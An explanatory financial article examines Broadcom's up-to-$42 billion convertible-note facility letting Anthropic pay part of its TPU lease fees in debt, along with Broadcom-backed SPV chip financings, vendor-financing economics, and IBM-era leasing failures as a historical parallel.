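# Broadcom's $42 billion loan to Anthropic and circular vendor financing

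## The companies, the chips and how supplier credit works

Broadcom, an American chip company, has agreed to let the AI developer Anthropic pay part of its rent on AI chips with debt instead of cash. Under an agreement dated 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic notes that can later become Anthropic shares. The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of chip capacity, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report of 1 October 2026. Anthropic did not expect to sell any of the notes before its initial public offering (IPO), which closed on 20 November.

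Economists use the term vendor financing for credit that a seller gives or arranges so that a customer can buy or lease the seller's products. The Broadcom deals combine several ordinary contracts. A loan is money that the borrower must repay later, usually with interest. A lease lets a customer use equipment for a set period in return for rent, while someone else owns it. A guarantee is a third party's promise to pay a lender if the borrower does not. A convertible note is a debt that can turn into shares of the borrower on agreed terms, so its holder can profit if the share price rises enough and is still owed repayment if it doesn't.

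### Who makes the chips and who uses them

The chips are tensor processing units, or TPUs, which specialise in the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a large AI model's computation. Google designs them and has developed several generations with Broadcom. Broadcom supplies the hardware. Anthropic rents it to train its Claude models and run them for customers.

TPUs are one of three kinds of chip that Anthropic relies on. In its announcement of 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors beside them, and called Amazon its primary cloud provider. The same announcement made public a new agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity, starting in 2027 and mostly in the United States. (The industry measures computing capacity by the electric power it draws. One gigawatt is roughly the output of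 a large nuclear reactor.)

Broadcom's own filing that day was more specific and covered two linked arrangements. In the first, Broadcom will supply Google with networking and other components for its AI racks through 2031. In the second, Anthropic gets Google-designed TPUs through Broadcom. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, put Anthropic's new capacity through Broadcom at 3.5 gigawatts, on top of 1 gigawatt already coming online in 2026 under an earlier deal with Google's cloud business. Broadcom disclosed in the filing that Anthropic's use of the expanded capacity depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success.

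Anthropic buys very little of this equipment. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Somebody else has to own and finance the chips. For one large batch of TPUs, outside lenders supplied the money and Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt.

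Broadcom also depends on Anthropic, which is on course to become its largest compute customer in 2027, according to the Reuters report. Broadcom now owns part of Anthropic too, having bought about $1 billion of its stock on 20 November (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

### Anthropic's finances

The risk of lending to Anthropic depends on what it earns, what it holds and what it has promised to pay. The figures come from its IPO prospectus, the Form S-1 it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. That version included results only to the end of June. An amendment of 2 November added the third quarter, and Rijo (2026) reviewed the changes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

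| 2026 | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3bn | $17.0bn | $33.2bn |
| Operating loss | $0.7bn | $0.6bn | $1.3bn |
| Net loss | $80.7bn | $23.3bn | $104bn |
| Part of net loss from revaluing convertible notes | $72.4bn | about $22bn | $94bn |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but growth is slowing. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing about 144% the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). According to the research firm PitchBook, sales through cloud platforms made up 48% of first-half revenue, and Anthropic books those sales at full price and counts the cloud partners' fees as an expense (EconoTimes, 2026, *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss*). A company that booked only its own share would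 report less revenue for the same business.

Anthropic roughly breaks even before interest, taxes and the revaluation of its debts. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter of the past seven according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), then lost $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short terms, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The higher price of short-term rentals partly explains why Anthropic wants long leases.

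The net loss is less alarming than it looks because it comes from revaluing convertible notes. Suppose a start-up sells a note for $100 that the holder can swap for ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the share price rises to $50, those ten shares are worth $500. A company that carries the note at its current value then records a debt of $500 and a loss of $400, though no cash has moved. If the holder converts, the debt disappears from the books and the older shareholders own a smaller slice of the company. That is a real cost to them, but the company never has to pay out the $400.

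Anthropic's convertible notes similarly became more valuable to their holders as its valuation rose, and it recorded the increase as a loss of $72.4 billion in the first half. The Associated Press article *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a nine-month figure of $94 billion. These losses came from older notes, since Anthropic did not plan to sell any of the Broadcom notes before the IPO. Subtracting the revaluation and the operating loss from the total first-half loss leaves about $7.6 billion of other losses.

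Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, on PitchBook's reading. That is a somewhat good sign for a lender, but the $321.4 billion of leases had not started, so Anthropic was not yet paying rent on them. Once Anthropic begins to use the Broadcom facility, its cash flow will also look healthier than if it paid the same rent in cash, because no cash leaves the company in the quarter when it pays with a note.

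*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the original prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at about $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. Nolan reports $146.6 billion at the end of September, but that figure measures liquidity, which includes a credit line Anthropic could draw on.

Anthropic (2026) has since announced gross proceeds of $91.6 billion from its share of its IPO and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of stock to seven companies, including Broadcom, Google and Nvidia. It expects to keep about $117 billion after fees, according to Zinner. Adding that to Mowshowitz's figure gives Anthropic roughly $248 billion, though this crude sum ignores whatever it has earned or spent since. Not all of the new money adds to what Anthropic could already draw on, because Google's purchase of about $10 billion of stock cut the further financing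 that Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion.

Anthropic's commitments have also grown. Its October filing left the total blank, but Mowshowitz used the filing to estimate roughly $800 billion. In the November amendment, Anthropic put the total at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion (including that first amount) by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045.

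At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. The payments due in the first year slightly exceed that, even before salaries. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year. The $248 billion would cover the first year three and a half times over, but only a little more than half of the payments due by the end of 2030. Anthropic therefore looks very safe as a debtor in 2027, but in 2030 it will be safe only if revenue keeps growing a great deal or investors are still willing to put in more.

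MarketWatch considers the schedule less extreme than some had feared. It cites PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes, whose pessimistic case starts only if spending on AI resources passes $600 billion before 2031. But the $447.5 billion counts only contracts Anthropic has already signed, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing power than those provide.

The timing helps explain why a company with that much cash would borrow from a supplier. Anthropic, which can choose whether to use the loan, was much smaller and poorer when Broadcom agreed to take the notes. Its publicly announced annualised revenue was about to pass $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It then raised $65 billion in a funding round in May and went public in November.

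### Why a seller lends to its own customer

A car loan from the manufacturer is a familiar form of vendor financing. A buyer who cannot pay $30,000 at once borrows the money from the carmaker's finance arm and repays it monthly over several years. If the payments stop, the lender takes the car back and sells it. A bank could make the same loan, but the carmaker has some advantages, the most obvious being that it also profits from selling the car.

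Suppose the car cost $24,000 to build. The buyer pays $8,000 and then stops paying, and the repossessed car sells for $15,000. Ignoring interest and repossession costs, a bank that had lent $30,000 would recover $23,000 and lose $7,000. The carmaker would recover the same amount but lose only $1,000, because it spent $24,000 on the car. Its margin absorbs most of the loss, so it can afford to lend to people whom a bank would turn away.

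This holds only if the carmaker would not otherwise have made the sale. If a cash buyer was waiting for the same car, lending to the weaker customer cost the carmaker the full $7,000.

Economists have studied the practice mostly as trade credit, the time that suppliers give business customers to pay their bills. In *Trade Credit: Theories and Evidence* (1997), Mitchell Petersen and Raghuram Rajan found that small American firms relied more on credit from suppliers when banks would not lend to them. They gave three reasons why suppliers lend when banks will not. A supplier learns about its customer from their dealings, such as the size and timing of orders. It can resell repossessed goods more easily than a bank can, because it already sells such goods. It also has a stake in the customer's survival, because a customer that stays in business will place more orders. Petersen and Rajan also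 found that firms with better access to credit extend more of it to others.

An earlier paper, *Vendor Financing* (1988) by Michael Brennan, Vojislav Maksimovic and Josef Zechner, added a pricing motive. A seller with market power may want to charge less to customers who can pay less, without cutting the price for everyone. It can do that by offering generous credit, which is worth most to the customers who need to borrow. On this account, vendor financing can be profitable even where banks compete hard and lend at fair rates.

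Much of this applies to Broadcom. It knows years ahead how much computing power Anthropic plans to install, and it earns a margin on the hardware. It can also borrow on better terms than Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by a research group that tracks AI computing, explains that Broadcom and Google each have a longer record and more varied sources of cash than Anthropic, so lenders accept lower interest when either company backs the debt. The supplier gets more orders in return for its backing.

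The analogy is weaker in other respects. Ordinary trade credit runs for weeks or months, and a single customer's bill rarely threatens the supplier. The Anthropic lease runs for five years, and evidence from small firms is a weak guide to a $42 billion exposure to one company. The chips are also harder to resell than a used car, which has millions of possible buyers, because a rack of TPUs is useful only to someone with a suitable data centre and software written for those chips. Even the margin argument depends on how scarce the chips are. Anthropic's costly short-term rentals in the third quarter suggest that computing power was in short supply. If other customers would have paid cash for the same hardware, Broadcom is closer to the carmaker that turned a cash buyer away.

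Sellers also lend because their rivals do. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has for several years used its financial strength to support sales. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was committing a "massive amount of its balance sheet" and that Broadcom had to do the same.

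## How the $42 billion of notes would pay the rent

Broadcom provides this support through a Note Purchase Agreement, Exhibit 4.4 to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its terms date from March, when Anthropic was a riskier borrower than it is now.

The Broadcom agreement is the largest financing document among the 33 exhibits Anthropic attached to the filing, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, which US securities rules allow for terms that are not material and that the company treats as confidential. It withheld the price of each pod (a large cluster of chips), several of the prices at which notes convert into shares, and the revenue targets that release some of Google's money, among other terms.

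Without the chip prices, an outsider can't tell whether the stated interest rate is the true cost of the credit. A seller that lends can charge a low rate and recover the difference by raising the price. If the part of the rent that Anthropic pays in notes were 5% higher than the cash price, the real cost of borrowing on a five-year note would rise from 9.3% a year to about 10.4%. A discount on the rent would lower it.

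### From a rent bill to a debt

Under an equipment lease, an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee. A separate Note Purchase Agreement lets Anthropic pay up to about 34% of those fees by giving Broadcom notes. The five-year rent was still about $125.2 billion in the final prospectus, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, a financial newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is about 14% of Anthropic's total spending commitments.

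The fees probably won't be level, because the chips will arrive over time, but a level rent makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Here is how one quarter would go if Anthropic also spread its notes evenly over the five years:

1. A fee of $6.26 billion falls due, which is $125.2 billion divided by 20 quarters.
2. Anthropic pays $4.16 billion in cash and issues a note for the other $2.1 billion.
3. Broadcom accepts the note as payment. It sends Anthropic no money, because under the agreement "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash".
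4. Three months later, interest of 2.25% (a quarter of the 9% annual rate) adds about $47 million to the debt. Anthropic now owes about $2.147 billion on the first note, and it uses a second note for part of the next fee.

The interest in the last step is capitalised (also called payment in kind), which means Anthropic adds it to the debt and it accrues interest itself. Anthropic therefore needs no cash for the $2.1 billion of rent or the interest until it repays the note. If the holder converts the note into shares, Anthropic never needs the cash.

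Broadcom may not end up holding the notes, because it could name a financing partner, according to the Reuters report on KSL. This probably means that a bank or fund would buy some of the notes from Broadcom, so Broadcom would get its rent in cash and Anthropic would owe the partner. Anthropic would owe the same amount, but the partner would bear the risk that Anthropic failed to pay, unless Broadcom promised to cover the partner's losses.

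### How fast the debt grows

The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". The interest compounds every quarter, so the effective annual rates are about 9.3% and 13.6%.

If Anthropic issues a note of size N at the end of each of n quarters, and interest runs at r per quarter, then after the last quarter it owes

N × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) ÷ r

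Suppose Anthropic issues a $2.1 billion note every quarter for five years, at 9% annual interest compounded quarterly. It would issue $42 billion of notes and owe about $52.3 billion at the end, of which $10.3 billion is interest. The first note would have grown to $3.2 billion, while the last would not yet have earned any interest. At 13% a year, the total would be about $57.9 billion.

The 13% figure is an extreme case because it assumes Anthropic is in breach for all five years. A breach in the final year seems more plausible. If only the last four notes carried 13% and the earlier ones stayed at 9%, the total at the end of the lease would rise by only about $130 million. The higher rate is a mild penalty unless the notes stay unpaid for years afterwards.

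The timing of the notes matters much more. The table below compares the even schedule with two others. In one, Anthropic pays the whole fee in notes from the first quarter until the notes total $42 billion, which takes a little under seven quarters. In the other, it pays in cash first and uses the notes at the end. All three schedules are illustrative and assume a level rent, no repayments before the end, and a contract that lets Anthropic pay an entire quarter's fee in notes.

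| When Anthropic issues $42bn of notes | Owed after five years at 9% | Owed after five years at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| As early as possible | $60.2bn | $70.5bn |
| Evenly | $52.3bn | $57.9bn |
| As late as possible | $44.8bn | $46.1bn |

At 9%, using the notes early would cost Anthropic $15.4 billion more than using them late. In return, it would keep $42 billion of cash for several years longer.

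The debt keeps growing after the lease ends, for as long as the notes are outstanding. On the even schedule, one more year would add $4.9 billion, and five more years would take the total to about $82 billion. The maturity date, when Anthropic must repay, therefore has a large effect on the final bill. So does the notes' ranking, which determines whether they are repaid before or after Anthropic's other debts if the company fails. The KSL report gives neither, so the totals above are best read as the size of the debt at a given time, not as a forecast of what Anthropic will pay.

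### Whether Anthropic has used the notes

Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before its IPO, which is now over. It priced the shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic has probably not issued any of the notes yet, because they can pay only lease fees, and there will be little or nothing to pay until Broadcom delivers chips and starts charging for them. Anthropic expected the new TPU capacity to come online from 2027. Lenders are financing one large part of it through a special purpose vehicle (a company set up for a single transaction), and deliveries for that part also start in calendar 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026).

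Anthropic has roughly $248 billion, so it may prefer to pay cash for a while once the fees start. If that money earns 4% a year, paying a $2.1 billion fee with a 9.3% note and keeping the cash would cost about $110 million a year, the difference between the interest owed and the interest earned.

The trade looks better later in the decade. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's longer-term committed payments, including the Broadcom leases, at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. It counts a further $213.8 billion that depends on a counterparty's financing, facilities or approvals, or that somebody can terminate. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027. If most of the rest goes ahead, Anthropic's bills will be far larger in 2029 than in 2027, and the right to pay a third of one rent bill in notes will be worth more. A company that expected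 this would spend its cash first and save the notes for later, which is also the cheapest of the three schedules in the table.

There are two reasons it might not. Anthropic could want the cash now for something that earns more than 9%, such as extra computing power in a shortage. And a reserve of notes is useful only if Broadcom still has to accept them when Anthropic needs them.

### The deposit and the default clauses

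Anthropic gave Broadcom some security before any note existed. KSL reported that Anthropic deposited cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more in certain circumstances. The cash is still Anthropic's asset, but Anthropic can't spend it on anything else. Broadcom would presumably take it if Anthropic failed to pay.

A deposit like this makes credit more expensive. A borrower that takes $100 at 9% and has to lock up $20 can use only $80. Its $9 of annual interest, minus whatever the deposit earns, is spread over that $80, so the rate is more than 11% if the deposit earns nothing. The Reuters report does not give the size of Anthropic's deposit, so the effect could be large or trivial. The duty to add more could be a bigger problem, because lenders usually ask for extra security when a borrower looks weaker, and a weaker borrower has less cash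 to spare.

Anthropic warned investors that certain payment or performance defaults could accelerate a substantial portion of its lease obligations, making that rent due immediately. The same defaults would limit Anthropic's ability to use the $42 billion facility to pay it.

An example shows the combined effect of the two clauses. Suppose Anthropic defaults after two years of level rent, with twelve quarterly fees remaining, worth about $75 billion. If the contract accelerated half of that, Anthropic would owe $37.6 billion at once, instead of $6.26 billion by the end of the quarter. Under the even schedule, it had planned to pay $25.2 billion of the remaining rent in notes, but it might now have to pay the entire accelerated amount in cash. It would also still owe about $18.2 billion on the notes from the first two years, which might or might not come due at the same time.

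The contract probably distinguishes lesser breaches from serious defaults. Anthropic could fall short of a lesser obligation and keep paying with notes at the higher 13% rate, while a serious default would accelerate the rent and restrict the use of notes. That would explain why the contract sets a rate for notes issued in a Breach Period even though a default restricts their use. This is an inference from the two terms, and the contract's definitions would decide any dispute.

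Acceleration clauses are common in leases and loans, and banks also stop lending to a customer in default. It would be reckless for Broadcom to promise to keep taking notes from a company that might never repay them. But these terms make the $42 billion weak insurance for Anthropic. The notes can help it through a year when rent exceeds revenue, but they would help much less in a crisis bad enough for it to miss a payment.

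### Broadcom's conflicting roles

Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's role as both hardware supplier and financing partner creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to the computing power it needs. It also warned that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could make it harder to obtain enough capacity.

The warning is not evidence of a quarrel, since a prospectus lists nearly every risk that a company's lawyers can think of. But the conflict would matter if racks arrived late or worked badly. An ordinary customer's best leverage is to withhold payment until the supplier fixes the problem. If Anthropic withheld rent, Broadcom might be able to treat that as a payment default, which could make the remaining rent due immediately and restrict the notes. Anthropic would be arguing about faulty equipment with the same company that decided whether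 to call in the debt. Much would depend on what the lease allows a tenant to do about faults.

Price is another source of conflict. As the lessor, Broadcom gains from a higher rent, and it also earns 9% on whatever part of that rent Anthropic pays in notes. A component shortage may create a further conflict, because Broadcom also supplies Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI models. Broadcom would have to choose between the two customers, one of which owed it money.

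Anthropic has other suppliers in Amazon and Nvidia, but it can't switch quickly. Part of its current capacity comes from two agreements with SpaceX that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors points out that either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for the first and March for the second. The longer-term capacity meant to replace them arrives later. If SpaceX gave notice early, Anthropic would be in a weak position to bargain with Broadcom or anyone else.

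Broadcom shares some of Anthropic's interests. As a lender, it wants Anthropic to survive and the chips to be used, because idle chips earn no revenue to repay the notes. Broadcom is also now a shareholder, but its $1 billion of stock is small next to $42 billion of possible notes, so in a dispute it would probably put its interests as a creditor first.

Investors can at least study Anthropic's relationship with Broadcom through both companies' filings. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings from 2026 and found that both companies named each other in only four of eighteen business relationships, including this one.

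### Is it really a loan?

Reuters described the deal as lending, and "loan" is a fair word for it, since Anthropic would take on a debt with a stated interest rate and have to repay it unless the notes became shares. But the word could mislead readers into thinking Anthropic would receive cash, when Broadcom will never transfer any of the $42 billion to it.

In cash terms, the notes most closely resemble deferred rent. Anthropic uses the chips now and pays for some of that use later, with interest. If a landlord let a tenant put off a third of the rent, few people would call it a loan, though the tenant's cash flow would look the same. But a note is a separate debt. Once Broadcom accepts one, that part of the rent counts as paid, and the note can remain outstanding after the lease ends. The notes also give Broadcom a right to shares, which a landlord doesn't usually get for deferring rent.

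The facility also works like a credit line. Anthropic can borrow up to a ceiling but need not use all of it, and interest starts only when it issues a note. Anthropic can spend the credit only on Broadcom's lease fees, whereas a company can spend an ordinary bank line on wages, electricity or another supplier's chips.

Calling it a delayed purchase of shares is more of a stretch, but could turn out to be accurate. If the notes convert, Broadcom will have exchanged the use of chips for part of Anthropic. If the whole $52.3 billion from the even schedule converted at the IPO price of $83, Broadcom would get about 630 million shares. Cape Fear Advisors counts about 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering, so Broadcom's new stake would be roughly 4.6%. In November, Broadcom bought 12 million shares, or about 0.1%, for cash.

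How far the notes resemble shares depends on the conversion price. If they convert at the market price on the day, Broadcom gets $52.3 billion of stock whether the shares have doubled or halved, so the notes are effectively a loan that Anthropic can repay in shares. If the price is fixed in advance at, say, $83 and the stock rises to $166, the notes convert into shares worth $104.6 billion, and most of Broadcom's profit comes from the rise in the share price rather than from rent or interest.

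Amazon's notes are an example of the second kind. They carry $6.2 billion of principal and convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. At the IPO price, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times the debt. Amazon invested years earlier, when Anthropic was a much riskier company, and the Broadcom notes are unlikely to produce a similar gain. The option to convert can still change a note's value and make it hard to measure. Before the IPO, Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

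Google also has a 2026 note purchase agreement with Anthropic, and in November it used an option in that agreement to buy $10 billion of shares directly. Broadcom's notes could also become stock without Anthropic ever repaying them in cash, but Anthropic owes the money until they convert.

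## The chip leases and Broadcom's guarantees to lenders

Broadcom also supports Anthropic by promising to cover some of the losses of outside lenders who put up the cash for the chips. Broadcom gets its money much sooner this way than when Anthropic pays rent with a note. It gave such guarantees twice in 2026, for deals of about $35 billion in June and $63 billion in October.

Both deals use a special purpose vehicle, or SPV. The SPV borrows money to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom. It leases the equipment to Anthropic and uses the rent to pay interest and repay the lenders. Since the SPV has no other business, its lenders can rely only on the rent, the resale value of the chips and whatever Broadcom has promised them.

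If the SPV in the October deal borrowed the whole $63 billion at once at 7%, and charged just enough rent to clear the debt in 20 equal quarterly payments, Anthropic would pay about $3.76 billion a quarter. That comes to $75.2 billion over five years, of which $12.2 billion would be interest. This estimate is rough because the 7% is a guess and the equipment will arrive in stages.

Broadcom would struggle to do this alone. It had $19.6 billion of cash and $66.7 billion of debt on 3 May 2026, according to its quarterly report. An SPV lets it sell the equipment for cash and keep only an obligation that it may never have to pay.

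### The $35 billion deal of June

Broadcom and two large investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, jointly announced the first deal (Apollo, 2026). It would finance more than 1 gigawatt of computing capacity at sites of the data-centre operator Fluidstack, starting in mid-2026. Campbell and Pau pointed out in *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* that the announcement left out Broadcom's role as guarantor, and they called the deal risky.

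Broadcom gave the main terms in its quarterly report. On 8 June it arranged for Apollo to take over certain agreements to buy AI racks, along with the related leases to a customer. The customer, which Broadcom didn't name, was Anthropic. Broadcom also signed a "backstop agreement" covering Anthropic's lease obligations over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion.

Broadcom guarantees only part of the debt. Atlas SP Partners, an Apollo affiliate, set up the SPV and split the financing into three tranches (slices of debt with different levels of risk), according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. Shortly before the deal closed, Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, put the tranches at about $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. Broadcom's guarantee covers the A1 and A2 notes,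 while holders of the B notes depend on Anthropic and the chips for repayment.

Broadcom's maximum exposure of $29 billion is a little lower than the combined A1 and A2 notes, probably because its exposure rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays rent. Anthropic will already have paid some rent on the first racks by the time the last ones are running, so the exposure never reaches the full amount borrowed.

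Accounts of what the backstop covers differ. The Paypers describes a promise to pay interest if Anthropic falls short, while Smalera calls it residual value support. Broadcom's wording, "lease obligations", is broader than interest and is the best evidence of the three. The $29 billion maximum must include repayment of the debt itself, because a $30 billion loan at 6%, repaid in equal instalments over five years, would cost only about $5 billion in interest.

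If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and either would reduce its loss. Suppose $20 billion of guaranteed rent remains when Anthropic stops paying. If Broadcom takes over the lease and finds another tenant at 60% of the old rent, it loses $8 billion over the remaining years. If no other company wants the racks where they stand, it loses the whole $20 billion.

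The guarantee made the debt much cheaper. The SPV sold the A1 notes to banks at one percentage point above US Treasuries, according to The Paypers, while Anthropic's notes to Broadcom carry 9% interest. The two debts also differ in other ways, so the gap does not isolate the guarantee's effect. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the guarantee got the senior tranches investment-grade ratings, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. Each percentage point saved on $29 billion reduces interest by $290 million a year.

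Broadcom mentions no fee in its description of the backstop. It probably benefits by selling the chips, which makes the guarantee a sort of discount. Broadcom loses money on the guarantee only if Anthropic doesn't pay, but the loss would then be large.

Lenders had little trouble passing the debt on. Roughly half of the $35 billion went to other investors, according to people Bloomberg interviewed for an article carried by Communications Today.

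### The $63 billion deal of October

The second deal was harder to arrange. In August, Broadcom was discussing a senior tranche of about $60 billion to $70 billion and a junior one of roughly $30 billion, for Anthropic and other companies. Dina reports that Broadcom would have guaranteed part of the senior tranche and that Apollo and Blackstone were both in the talks. The deal that Broadcom and its financial partners announced on 26 October was smaller, covered only Anthropic, and did not list Apollo among its lead partners.

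The senior part is now first-lien debt, which has first claim on the chips and the rent. Second-lien lenders have a claim on the same collateral but get nothing from a sale until the first lien is paid in full. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL, cites two people familiar with the deal who put the first lien at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. That leaves about $19.5 billion of second-lien debt.

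Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first lien. Blackstone is the only provider of what the announcement calls the "committed portion" of the second lien, which suggests that part of that lien may still need a lender.

Broadcom's promise also changed, from a planned guarantee of a portion of the senior debt in August to "residual value support" equal to the entire first lien by October. The Wall Street Journal reported that some banks wavered and that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, accepted higher rates. A larger guarantee would fit that account, since nervous lenders usually ask for more protection as well as more interest. But the guarantee may not have grown much, because the August terms were still under discussion and "a portion" could have meant nearly all of the debt.

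An extra percentage point on $63 billion would cost about $630 million in the first year. Anthropic would pay that if the SPV passed it on in the rent, and Broadcom would bear it if it cut chip prices to keep the rent down.

Broadcom promised more support in October than in June, but it covers a smaller share of the financing. The October support is 69% of the total, while Broadcom's maximum exposure in June was about 83% of the $35 billion. Blackstone and any other second-lien lenders are therefore taking more risk on Anthropic and the chips than the unprotected lenders did in June. This is some evidence against the idea that only Broadcom is willing to bear such risk, though these lenders will presumably charge heavily for it.

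In August, Nvidia presented a plan with six financial firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion over the long term for AI computing. According to the South Korean news report *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026), the financial firms are meant to judge the equipment's value independently, whereas Broadcom takes on the risk that its own chips lose value.

### What residual value support covers

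Residual value is what equipment is worth after a period of use. A company that gives residual value support promises to pay lenders some or all of the shortfall if the equipment is worth less than expected.

Suppose the lease ends with $30 billion of first-lien debt outstanding and the chips sell for $12 billion. The first-lien lenders receive all $12 billion, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $18 billion. The second-lien lenders recover nothing. The example assumes that Broadcom's support covers the whole first-lien shortfall, that the sale has no costs and that the SPV has no other cash.

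The table extends the example to other sale prices, assuming that all $19.5 billion of the second lien is also unpaid.

| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Second-lien lenders recover |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30bn | $0 |
| $12bn | $18bn | $0 |
| $30bn | $0 | $0 |
| $40bn | $0 | $10bn |
| $49.5bn | $0 | $19.5bn |

The second-lien lenders protect Broadcom by absorbing losses before it does. If the SPV owed $49.5 billion and sold the chips for only $30 billion, Broadcom would lose nothing.

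Unlike a loan, this kind of support requires Broadcom to pay nothing at the start, and it may never have to pay anything. The support is also not a full guarantee of Anthropic's rent.

Suppose Anthropic pays all its rent on time, and after the lease ends the chips sell for $12 billion against $30 billion of first-lien debt. Broadcom would owe the $18 billion shortfall, while a company that had guaranteed the rent would owe nothing. Now suppose Anthropic stops paying halfway through the lease, but computing power is scarce and the chips sell for more than the first-lien debt. A rent guarantor would have to make the missing payments, at least until the sale, but Broadcom would owe nothing under pure residual value support.

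So Broadcom could lose money even if the customer never defaults, and it could avoid a loss after a default if the chips held their value.

The actual contract may blur this distinction, depending on what triggers payment. Broadcom did not give a trigger in its announcement, and 황 reported the next day that the payment conditions were undisclosed. Broadcom also filed a Form 8-K, which US companies use to report major events, on 27 October. It filed under Item 2.03, which covers direct financial obligations and certain off-balance-sheet arrangements. AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026), a news summary, found no detailed terms in the excerpt it reviewed. It is therefore unclear whether Broadcom pays only when the lease ends on schedule or also when Anthropic defaults.

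The support probably covers an early default as well as the end of the lease, because it equals the whole $43.5 billion first lien. If rent gradually repays that debt, the lenders will be owed less when the lease ends, and support that applied only then could be smaller. Reuters interprets the support similarly, as "effectively providing a significant guarantee".

The repayment schedule matters as much as the trigger. If $30 billion remained after five years, rent would have repaid only $13.5 billion of the first lien. If equal quarterly payments at 7% interest instead cleared the first lien over those five years, the balance would fall to $30 billion after 21 months, and Broadcom could lose money only on an early default.

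Broadcom might not lose money even then. A fall from $63 billion to $12 billion over five years is a decline of about 28% a year. At a steady rate, the chips would still be worth about $35 billion after 21 months, more than the $30 billion owed. On these assumptions, the chips would be worth more than the first-lien debt throughout the lease, if the SPV could find a buyer at those values. Broadcom could lose money if the chips' value dropped suddenly, or if the loan left a large balance until the end.

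### IBM's new machines and the leasing companies

Leasing companies have suffered sudden drops of this kind before. In the 1960s, IBM rented out most of its computers. Independent leasing companies bought IBM's System/360 machines and leased them for less. This was profitable only if the machines stayed in demand for longer than IBM's rents implied, so many of these companies spread the purchase cost over eight or ten years in their accounts.

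IBM announced its next line, System/370, in 1970. The older computers worked as well as before, but customers could now get more computing for their money, so the leasing companies had to cut rents or leave machines idle. Those that had assumed a long useful life for their machines had been reporting profits that depended on rents they would never collect.

Underwriters at Lloyd's of London made the same bet in the 1970s. They sold policies that protected leasing companies and their lenders when customers ended leases early and the returned machines could not earn enough elsewhere. IBM then introduced much cheaper computing power, including the 4300 series in January 1979. Customers returned their old machines, and the policies cost the underwriters hundreds of millions of dollars. Itel, a large leasing company that had relied on this insurance, filed for bankruptcy in 1981.

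Broadcom's position resembles that of the Lloyd's underwriters. Both received a benefit early (a premium for Lloyd's, a chip sale for Broadcom) in return for covering a later fall in the value of someone else's equipment. Insuring many leases would normally have spread the underwriters' risk, but one product launch hit all the leases. Broadcom's risk is even more concentrated, with one tenant and one family of chips.

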